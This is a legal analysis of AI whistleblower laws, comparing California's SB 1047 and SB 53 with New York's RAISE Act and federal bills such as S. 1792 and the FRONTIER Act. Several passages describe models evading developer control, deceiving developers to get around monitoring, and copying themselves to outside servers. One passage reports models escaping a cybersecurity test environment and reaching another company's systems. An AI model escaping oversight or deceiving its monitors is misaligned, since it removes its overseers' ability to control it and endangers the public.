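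Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee, told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because people in the industry felt muzzled by punitive nondisclosure agreements (*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). The bill already had a narrower clause when it reached her committee, so she presumably meant that she helped expand it.

Most of the public argument was about developers' duties, but some concerned terms that whistleblowers would also have had to rely on. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law but worried that it appeared in too many of the bill's definitions and standards. It wanted "concrete benchmarks" for developers and for the officials who would hold them to account, and Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording. The final bill listed considerations for judging reasonable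 care but did not define "unreasonable risk".

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but thought its definition of harm was too narrow. It called the $500 million threshold "remarkably high" and warned that developers would struggle to apply it in early testing. An employee with less information would have had the same difficulty. The institute wanted the threshold removed and property damage counted in weapons cases. The June amendments added mass casualties as an alternative to the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct, but the legislature kept the figure and never added property damage to the definition for weapons.

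Industry opponents attacked the bill more broadly. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the threats as "imagined" and said the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction". The Senate committee replied that leading AI researchers and executives had publicly warned of the same threats. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported that the chamber considered the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and wanted regulation left to the federal government. The chamber complained that developers would have to judge a model's safety before training it, when they had nothing to test.

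These objections are weaker against the whistleblower clause than against the rest of the bill. A company could have complied with the clause without predicting anything, as long as it didn't retaliate against an employee who wrote to the attorney general. And if the threats were imaginary, few employees could have shown reasonable cause to believe in them.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill sorted models by computing power and cost instead of by the risks of their use. He argued that it would have missed small models in high-risk settings while overregulating large models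 that did harmless work.

The reasons in that summary do not include the whistleblower clause, and the objection about size does not apply well to it. The danger ground expressly covered small models, but only at companies that had also trained a covered model or worked for a developer that had. Newsom could not have kept the clause and rejected the rest, because a California governor can strike individual spending items but must otherwise accept or veto the whole bill. His veto is therefore weak evidence of what he thought about protecting people who report lawful dangers. A year later he signed SB 53, which protects some of them.

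## SB 53: a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk

SB 53 protects two kinds of reports by employees of frontier AI companies. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report a danger even if no one has broken a law. Any employee can report that the company has violated SB 53, which made some previously lawful conduct illegal, such as ignoring a published safety plan. The definition of a reportable danger is the more demanding of the two, and a danger can fail to meet it in many ways.

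### What an employee must have reason to believe

The danger clause is in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code (FindLaw, text as of January 2026). It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects covered employees, roughly those who work on the risk of serious AI incidents. A developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing information, or use a contract or policy to stop her, if she has reasonable cause to believe the information shows that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk".

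"Catastrophic risk" has its own definition, in the California Labor Code's *Labor Code section 1107*. When the two sections are read together, she needs grounds for believing all of the following:

- there is a "foreseeable and material risk" from the company's development, storage, use or release of a foundation model;
- the model would "materially contribute" to the harm;
- the harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss;
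- the harm would arise from "a single incident";
- in that incident, the model would do one of three listed things;
- no exclusion applies;
- the risk results in a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

"Specific and substantial" reverses the word order of the older federal phrase, probably with no change in meaning. A California court could borrow the federal factors of likelihood, timing and gravity, although federal rulings on the phrase don't bind it. Gravity would add little, since harm to more than 50 people is plainly grave. Likelihood and timing could matter a great deal, because an employee might have to show that a catastrophe was near enough to count as specific, as well as large enough for section 1107.

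The words "resulting from" are awkward because a risk is itself a danger. The most natural reading is that the danger and the risk concern the same possible catastrophe, which the employee must be able to describe concretely. On a more generous reading, the danger could be smaller than the risk it results from. Suppose a model can help people make chemical weapons that would kill hundreds, and an employee learns that someone is using it to plan an attack on a room of ten. She could argue that this smaller danger results from the catastrophic risk. Courts must construe the act liberally, which supports her, but she would still have to establish the larger risk.

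A purely financial catastrophe may not qualify. If a model acting alone could steal $2 billion from banks, the loss would be large enough for a catastrophic risk, but the employer could argue that it endangers money and not "public health or safety". The employee could reasonably answer that the $1 billion figure would then have very little effect in the whistleblower chapter, but a court might not accept that argument.

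### How likely and how large the harm must be

Section 1107 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person could anticipate it, and material if it matters enough to affect a decision. Under SB 1047, an employee would have needed grounds for calling a risk unreasonable, and the company could have replied that it had taken every sensible precaution. That reply is weaker under SB 53, because a risk can be foreseeable and material even if the company was careful.

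An unlikely harm might be material if it is large enough. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about misleading statements to investors, the US Supreme Court judged whether an uncertain event was material by weighing both its probability and its magnitude. A California court that took the same approach could find a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths material. The employee would still have to show that the danger was specific.

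The model has to be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. Its training does not have to exceed 10^26 operations, as long as its developer has trained or begun training a model above that threshold. The full act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains two nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk. The one that governs companies' publishing duties covers only "frontier models" above the computing threshold, while the whistleblower definition covers any foundation model. A covered employee can therefore report a danger from a small general-purpose model even if the company has no duty to publish anything about it. A system built only to design proteins would probably fall outside both definitions. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders,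 criticized an early draft of the bill for leaving out specialized biology models of this kind.

The words "development, storage, use, or deployment" let an employee report a model before its release, or stored model files that would be easy to steal. "Materially contribute" means the model need not be the sole cause. A terrorist who follows a chatbot's instructions is the main cause of an attack, but the chatbot can still have contributed materially.

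The threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an accident that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 would meet it. A fall in share value does not count toward the $1 billion, so an employee couldn't reach that figure by predicting that a scandal would wipe out a company's stock.

### Three kinds of conduct and three exclusions

A harm of the required size counts only if it comes from an incident in which the model does one of three things:

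- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The entry on weapons covers a model that helps a human attacker, but the entry on cyberattacks and crimes applies only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's final category for other harms of comparable severity. If a model that runs part of the electricity grid causes a deadly blackout by mistake, none of SB 53's entries applies, because the model has not built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The AI Whistleblower Initiative raised a similar example about the early draft and asked for a catch-all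 category, but legislators did not add one.

Section 1107 then excludes three sources of risk, including information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't rely on this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. The section also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

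The remaining exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing nuclear tests in Nevada. The scope of the exclusion is unclear. If an agency lawfully buys a model that then escapes its control, the risk comes partly from the agency's use and partly from the company's design. An employee who reports the design fault has a decent argument that the exclusion doesn't apply, but can't be sure the argument would succeed.

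To see how the parts work together, suppose a covered employee finds that an unreleased model can guide untrained people through making and spreading a lethal virus as well as a specialist could. The company plans to release it next week with a filter that failed in a third of her tests, and an outbreak could kill thousands. Her report would very likely meet every part of the definition. A change to a single fact could cost her the protection:

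| Changed fact | Part of the definition that she may fail |
|---|---|
| A public laboratory manual gives substantially the same instructions | The exclusion for public information |
| The model can help only with a poison that could harm about 30 people | More than 50 people |
| The model helps criminals shut down hospital computers, and the criminals direct each step | The listed kinds of conduct |
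| The model's advice could lead to hundreds of unconnected poisonings, each with one or two victims | A single incident |
| The company has not begun to build the model, and she has no test results | A specific danger |

### How the definition changed during 2025

The March 27, 2025, draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was much shorter than the final act and dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Under that draft, an employee could report that the company's activities posed what it called a "critical risk" without also having to show a specific and substantial danger.

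By July the bill also required large developers to publish safety plans. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 16 hearing, describes the July 8 version and the amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted. The table compares three versions of the bill, the last of which contains the definition that Governor Newsom signed into law.

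| | March 27 | July 8 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
| How the harm must arise | No limit to one incident | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any cyberattack | A model conducts or assists one | A model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
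| Other crimes by a model | Most serious crimes, with limited human intervention | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| What an employee could report | A critical risk | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |

In its July analysis, the committee defended the high threshold as a way to capture "only the most dire situations". It also relied on a report from a working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The group had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee argued that each capability on the bill's list, including help with cyberattacks, had required expert knowledge before frontier models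 existed.

Industry groups disagreed. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that existing software could "assist in a cyberattack", so the definition did not isolate the risks specific to advanced AI. It also said that the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" was contradictory and vastly expanded the bill. The Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had dismissed the threats SB 1047 addressed as imagined, thought the new definition was vague and left too much to the subjective judgment of whistleblowers and regulators.

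The July amendments lowered the number of victims from 100 to 50. The committee explained most of its other amendments at length, but not that one. In early September, legislators rewrote the bill so heavily on the Assembly floor that it had to return to the committee, as its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

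According to a second committee analysis, prepared for that hearing on September 11, legislators had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). They had tightened several definitions, merged the separate list of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, added the exclusions and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

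The public record doesn't show who asked for each change. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener said soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people would make unfair use of the law more likely.

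Some changes helped whistleblowers, such as halving the casualty figure and covering harm to which a model will "materially contribute" instead of harm that it "will result in". But the final text is much harder to satisfy than the March draft for anyone worried about a cyberattack that people direct or harm spread over many events.

### Reporting a violation of SB 53

Newsom's working group noted that a company may break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, and suggested that legislators protect reports about a wider range of conduct. SB 53 does so through the danger clause. It also makes that conduct illegal for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

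AGORA's copy of the act sets out the duties. Every frontier developer must:

- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk, though a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances;
- publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model;
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

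A large developer must also write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must not mislead anyone about its compliance. It must summarize its risk assessments in its transparency reports and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

Breaching these duties violates a state statute, so California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a breach with reasonable cause. SB 53 confirms that employees outside the covered group keep this protection. LawAI considers it a major success of SB 53 because employees can, for the first time, safely tell the authorities that a company's public account of its safety work is false.

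Section 1102.5 also allows reports to more officials, including the Office of Emergency Services. For a danger that breaks no law, the only recipients outside the company that section 1107.1 lists are the attorney general and federal authorities. A covered employee who reported a lawful danger to the Office of Emergency Services might therefore not be protected.

Luskin finds the list unclear. She asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The act largely settles the first question, because it requires the attorney general to report on these disclosures to California's legislature every year, starting in 2027. It does not settle whether a member of Congress counts.

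An employee who reports a violation does not have to estimate casualties. If the San Francisco engineer's company were a large frontier developer and had promised in its framework to run the cyberattack test it dropped, she could report the broken promise without knowing whether the model was dangerous. The company made no such promise, but if its transparency report implied that it had run the test, she could report a misleading statement. The danger clause would probably not protect her even if she were a covered employee and the model proved dangerous, because the model would be helping people plan attacks that they then directed themselves.

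This protection depends heavily on what the company promises. The act lists the topics a framework must address but lets the company set the standards, and vaguer commitments leave employees fewer possible breaches to report. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that openly admits a serious risk and releases the model anyway may still comply with SB 53 if it follows its framework.

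The duty to report incidents covers few early warnings. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the company reports an incident on time, it has met this duty, so an employee who is still worried has no violation of it to disclose.

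In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, an opinion article for the news site Transformer, Ganz and Koch argue that the law wrongly puts the heaviest responsibility on a small group of employees, who must risk their careers to raise the alarm. Companies must summarize their risk assessments, but in Ganz and Koch's reading they need not disclose the specifics of a risk, update an assessment when they discover a new one, or act before harm occurs. This criticism is fair where a company promised little, but it goes slightly too far for large developers, which must describe in their frameworks how they will reduce catastrophic risks and then do what they described. If such a developer finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold the company set, and skips the safeguards it promised, it breaks the law even if no one has been hurt yet.

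### The 49-death objection

LawAI's best-known example is a risk of 49 deaths, which seems to fall below the definition's threshold for reporting to the government, even if the company is ignoring the risk. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's law, which has no threshold. Luskin also considers the threshold arbitrary and too high.

The example is slightly too simple, since 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough. The definition also depends on how much harm a risk could cause, not on the most likely toll. Few people who discover that a model can help spread a virus could rule out more than 50 deaths. For weapons and escaped models, where the possible harm has no obvious limit, the threshold may exclude few serious warnings. The threshold matters more where the harm is naturally limited, as with a model that could seize control of one small chemical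 plant with 30 workers.

The committee answered that the bill should deal only with the worst situations. That is a sensible reason to limit expensive duties such as writing safety frameworks, but a weaker reason to limit a ban on retaliation, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative pointed out when the threshold was still 100 people. Complying costs companies little, since they only have to tell employees their rights and not punish them, and the group estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people would be in a position to make such reports.

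Gandhi's concern about trade secrets is a better argument for a limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be a casualty count. The danger clause protects disclosures to officials and certain people inside the company, not to newspapers. The act also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and directs the attorney general to consider trade secrets before sharing those reports with other agencies. These safeguards would protect trade secrets just as well in a report about 20 possible deaths.

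### Scattered harms and attacks that people direct

LawAI also criticizes the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. If one model could kill hundreds of people through separate channels and at different times, an employee might be unable to report it as a catastrophic risk. For example, a model that had escaped its developer could cause a series of small accidents over a year, none with more than a few victims.

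The employee could argue that the escape was the incident and the accidents were its consequences. SB 53 does not define "incident", and a single release of a virus would surely count as one even if people went on dying for months. But the drafting history makes the argument harder, because legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" after industry groups complained that they made the bill too broad. A court would hesitate to read "incident" widely enough to cover what those words had covered.

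LawAI reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, whatever its scale. That reading is plainly right when the attacker approves each step. It's less clear when someone tells a model to disable a hospital network and then walks away, because the model may carry out the attack with no meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision". An employee could reasonably argue that the definition covers this case, and the argument will matter more as models work for longer without help.

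The industry coalition answered that criminals can already use ordinary software for these attacks. The committee had rejected that view in July, writing that a frontier model could both write malicious code and find weaknesses to exploit without expert help. Legislators nevertheless accepted the narrower wording two months later, saying they did so to address opposition concerns rather than citing new evidence that the danger was small. The critics have the better case here, because if a model lets an amateur cause a billion-dollar attack, the public has the same reason to want a warning whether or not the amateur supervised it.

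### Uncertainty before speaking

LawAI fears that people will stay silent because they can't tell whether a risk is large enough. Luskin expects the qualifications to make lawsuits long and expensive. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a problem would cause.

Rosenberg overstates what the law requires. An employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof, and LawAI itself counts this standard among the law's strengths. The standard is still difficult to meet because her belief must cover so many things at once. The AI Whistleblower Initiative observed that a problem that ends in catastrophe "may initially just 'look odd'" to the researcher who finds it. She may then have excellent evidence that something is wrong but almost none about how large the eventual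 harm would be. A fixed number looks clearer than an open phrase such as "substantial and specific danger", but it helps her only if she can estimate the size of the harm.

The San Francisco Public Press made the stronger claim that most safety problems, apart from a correctly predicted catastrophe, become reportable only after someone has been hurt. This confuses two definitions. The requirement of actual harm appears in the list of critical safety incidents, which determines which employees are covered and which events companies must report. The danger clause covers company activities that "pose" a danger resulting from a risk, and an employee can report that danger before any injury. When the newspaper asked Wiener about timing, he correctly answered, "I think it would be before or after."

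Even when an employee satisfies every part of the definition, the danger clause can protect her job but does not require anyone to address the danger. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### New York relied on its existing law

New York's legislature also passed a bill for frontier developers in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that reached Governor Hochul protected employees and contractors who reported problems and set a $10,000 penalty for each violation of those protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The governor's office then proposed replacing the bill's text with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53, and the bill's sponsors negotiated to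 keep some stronger provisions.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025. The San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law for AI employees instead of adopting California's danger clause. Workers there can report a "substantial and specific danger" without having to meet a casualty threshold, identify one of three kinds of model conduct or hold a safety job. Unlike Californians, they must usually go to their employer first. A researcher in New York who discovers that a model could help criminals disable a hospital can therefore base her claim on how serious and close the danger is. In San Francisco, her claim under SB 53's danger clause could fail because the criminals were directing the model.

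## The federal bill: a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger

Unlike SB 53's danger clause, a bill before Congress would let people report dangers from human-directed attacks. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, including Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu back a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460.

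Under S. 1792, people in any state could report a danger from AI without estimating casualties or matching the danger to a list of model behaviors. But the bill protects reports that someone has failed to respond to a danger, so it may not cover an employee's first warning if no one has yet had a chance to respond.

### What a person could report

The bill would forbid retaliation against covered individuals (current and former employees and contractors) for giving information about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". They could go to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a person inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. An AI violation is either of the following:

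- any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed during it;
- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The clause on federal law is an ordinary violation requirement, and breaches of state law don't satisfy it. A California developer that ignored its published safety framework would break SB 53 but not necessarily any federal statute, so an employee who reported the breach might still have to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law.

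The failure-to-respond clause is danger-based protection because it applies even if nobody has broken a law. So is the protection for reporting an AI security vulnerability, which is a lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. "Emerging" technology means systems about as capable as the best of their time, or better. If an engineer learned that forty contractors shared one password to the server that holds an unreleased model, she could report it without showing that a thief had noticed or that the model would be dangerous if stolen.

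The security definition is narrower in other respects. It covers a lapse that lets a person, company or foreign government acquire the technology. If a model copies itself to an outside server, it is not obvious that anyone has acquired it, and an intruder who tampers with a model without taking it has not acquired it. The definition would also stop covering a company's older models as the state of the art advanced. Employees worried about any of these cases would have to use the failure-to-respond clause.

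### No casualty count, and almost any kind of AI

S. 1792 sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar figure. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the example of chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their delusions, which can contribute to mental health crises. These harms happen to people one at a time, so SB 53's danger clause, which requires a single incident with more than 50 victims, would almost never cover them. Under the federal bill, an employee could report that her company had seen the pattern in its own data and left the chatbot unchanged.

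Sayidali and colleagues call the federal approach "considerably broader" than California's and arguably better suited to uncertain risks. They are right about how large the harm must be, but the federal bill could be about as demanding as SB 53 on likelihood and timing, because courts have held that remote or ill-defined dangers are not "substantial and specific". But the bill refers to a danger that AI "may pose", which should help an employee who can't say that harm is certain.

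The bill also adds dangers to national security to the health and safety dangers covered by the law for federal employees. This would matter when a danger doesn't obviously threaten people nearby, such as when a model gives a foreign government useful help with missile guidance or a developer sells the military a model that someone has secretly trained to favor another country. Supporters emphasized this addition. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said the bill would bring national security concerns to regulators "before they spiral into preventable harm", according to a press release from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

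But the bill does not define national security, and the rulings on federal employees don't show how specific a danger to it must be, because they concern dangers to public health or safety. The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, which probably excludes giving classified material to an official who isn't cleared to see it.

The bill's definition of AI is very broad. A system needs to fit only one of five descriptions, which include systems that learn from data and improve, systems that do tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". The definition has no computing threshold, so it would include a system built only to design proteins, which SB 53 probably doesn't cover. Almost any business that pays people to work can count as an employer, so the bill would cover OpenAI and also a hospital that uses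 software to read scans.

The main exclusion is for a "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". The bill's examples, a word processor and a map navigation system, are fairly harmless, but the exclusion could also cover a popular car with driver-assistance software. An engineer at the carmaker could argue that the exclusion appears only in the definition of "artificial system", and that the description of AI as a set of techniques doesn't use that term. The carmaker would answer that her reading gives the exclusion no effect. A court might exclude incidental uses such as spell-checking but not software that steers a car, though nothing in the bill requires that result.

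### A warning before anyone could respond

Suppose a tester finds that a model can guide an untrained person through making a lethal virus, and nobody else knows. She emails her manager at ten in the morning, and he fires her at noon for sending the email. When she sent it, the danger existed, but the company had not yet failed to respond to it.

Federal employees can report a danger itself. Covered employees in California can report that the company's activities pose one, and New Yorkers can report a dangerous practice. Under S. 1792, the tester's employer could argue that her email wasn't a protected disclosure because it described a danger and not a failure to respond to it.

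The wording looks deliberate, because Coons's office also described the bill as protecting disclosures of "failures to respond to substantial dangers". Sayidali and colleagues instead describe it as protecting employees who disclose a danger. Most people would want the bill to work that way, but this description omits the requirement of a failure to respond, which an employer's lawyer would rely on.

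The bill's reasonable-belief clause does not protect the tester. It covers information about "any conduct that the covered individual reasonably believes constitutes" an AI violation or security vulnerability, so a person can be mistaken and still be protected. The tester would be protected if she reasonably but wrongly believed that her manager had seen the result last week and ignored it, or that a working safeguard was useless. But she knows that she is the first to find the problem, so she can't reasonably believe that anyone has already failed to deal with it.

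She would have other arguments:

- **The company had already failed.** AI developers have known for years that models might help people make biological weapons. If this company trained the model without planning adequate safeguards, it had arguably failed to respond to that danger before she ran her test.
- **Congress meant to protect first reports.** The bill expressly covers reports to a supervisor, and the most natural time to tell a supervisor about a danger is when you discover it. The employer could answer that the provision still has plenty of use for breaches of law, security lapses and repeated warnings.
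- **Firing her was the failure.** The company dismissed the person who found the danger instead of fixing it. The difficulty is that she sent her email before this happened, so it is hard to call the email information about it.

The argument that the company had already failed to respond to the danger seems the best of these, though it depends on what the company knew and did beforehand. A judge who cared about the bill's purpose might accept any of the arguments, but the tester has to decide whether to send the email long before a judge rules.

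In many real cases the problem would not arise, because the employee would be objecting to a decision the company had already made. If the whole team has seen a failed test and the release date hasn't moved, the employee already has a response to complain about. The problem is worst for employees who discover a new danger, and the government might most want to hear from them quickly.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen this risk beforehand and reported it to a government body. S. 1792 would give her a strong claim if she knew that managers had been told about the weakness and ran the evaluation anyway. If she found the weakness herself and went straight to a regulator, OpenAI could say that it never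 had a chance to fix it. The security clause might not help her, since the weakness let a model escape but did not obviously let a person acquire one.

S. 1792 doesn't require employees to go to their employer first, which New York usually does. Its wording would still give them a reason to do so, because an employee whose manager has ignored her warning can report that as a failure to respond. But the first internal report, which creates the evidence of that failure, has the weakest protection. Her safest course would be to find out who already knows about the danger and what they decided, and to include that decision in her memo along with the danger.

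An employee who finds a security lapse doesn't face this problem, because the lapse itself is reportable. The engineer with the shared password would be protected at ten o'clock on Monday, while the tester with the virus result might not be. There seems to be no good reason to treat them differently.

Congress could close the gap by defining an AI violation to include the danger itself as well as a failure to respond to it. The current wording has some merit, because safety testers report dangerous findings as part of their ordinary work. If each report were a protected disclosure, a company that later dismissed a tester for poor performance might face a claim. But the tester would still have to link the dismissal to a report, so the risk seems tolerable.

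### Who decides what is appropriate

The bill doesn't define "appropriately" or tell any agency to define it, so the employee has to judge first whether the company responded appropriately. If she is punished and complains, the Department of Labor would consider whether her belief was reasonable, and a federal court might do so later. Neither would need to find that the company's response was actually inadequate.

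Suppose the tester keeps her job and the company adds a filter that blocks nine in ten requests for help with the virus. She thinks letting one in ten through is far too many and writes to a member of Congress. The company says that reasonable people can disagree about how good a filter must be. The Federal Circuit rejected a similar argument in the 2008 Chambers ruling. But the word "appropriately" in S. 1792 could revive it, because it makes the quality of management's response part of what she is reporting.

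I don't think the argument should succeed even so.

If reasonable people can disagree about whether the filter is adequate, she can reasonably believe it is inadequate, and under the bill her belief only has to be reasonable. She could support that belief by pointing to the company's own safety rules, the practices of rival developers, or a cheap precaution that managers rejected.

Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, wants the definition of an AI violation to cover an employer's failure to follow its internal safety and security protocols. She argues that this would have covered many of the concerns that employees took to the press, such as complaints that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. An employee can much more easily show that her company skipped a step in a written procedure than that it handled a danger badly. The change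 would also help an employee who doesn't yet know whether a model is dangerous because the company skipped the relevant test. But companies could respond by writing vaguer protocols, as they can with their published frameworks under SB 53.

### Support for the definition and objections to it

Supporters mostly defend the principle that people should be able to report dangers before lawmakers have banned them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter in which 22 advocacy groups wrote that past disclosures by technology workers were often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Coons argued that technology companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators or the public do. Both arguments support protecting people who report dangers in general, but neither explains why a person should have to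 wait for a failure to respond.

Employers have more reason to object to the bill's loose wording. "Any failure", "appropriately", "may pose" and "could potentially" all favor the whistleblower, and the definition of AI covers businesses that have never thought of themselves as AI companies. The Chamber of Progress's complaint about subjective judgment in SB 53 would be stronger against this bill. The court rulings on "substantial and specific danger" answer part of that complaint, but they don't clarify "appropriately" or "national security", which would be new to this kind of claim.

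As with the California texts, though, a mistaken report would do limited harm, because it would go to officials or people inside the company, who could ignore it.

### The 2026 versions and SB 53

S. 1792 has no clause on preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. If it passed by itself, Californians could probably use both it and SB 53. Some other federal proposals would override state laws, and they differ in what they would give whistleblowers in exchange.

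Senate amendment 6115, Grassley and Coons's amendment to the annual defense bill, probably keeps both the danger standard and the problem with first warnings, since Sayidali and colleagues call it "nearly identical" to S. 1792. They also say it improves on S. 1792 by covering contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on June 4, 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that it borrowed whistleblower provisions from earlier bipartisan bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee whistleblower protections among the draft's rules for frontier models. Neither description shows whether an employee could report a danger that broke no law. Sayidali and colleagues praise the draft only "to an extent".

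For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), it would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, and would create federal whistleblower standards that state attorneys general could enforce. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. A federal danger clause might therefore have replaced SB 53's for a covered employee in California. If the federal clause used the wording of S. 1792, she would have gained protection for smaller harms but perhaps lost it for a first warning.

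Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". His group had endorsed S. 1792, so his complaint was about preemption, not whistleblower protection. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

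**The FRONTIER Act.** The draft's sponsors later split it into separate bills and put its safety rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23. This bill has no whistleblower clause. The sponsors may have left employment law to another committee, since *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they divided the draft by committee. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, AI companies would have new federal duties, but their employees would have no new federal protection for reporting breaches.

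The act requires the Commerce Department to set up a confidential way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee could presumably use it, but nothing in the act would stop her employer from firing her if it found out. The department must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public.

The federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, including the thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion and the requirement of a single incident. But it adds a "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. A model that helped criminals build a tool for attacking hospitals could therefore meet the definition even if the criminals directed every step, a kind of case SB 53 seems to leave out. However, the definition is used to determine what companies must assess and disclose and doesn't affect what employees may report.

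The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures by developers about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting by developers. SB 53's rules on transparency reports and incident reports clearly fall within these areas. A state could argue that those rules aren't "new" because they took effect in January 2026, but the bill would also bar states from enforcing such rules, not just from adopting them.

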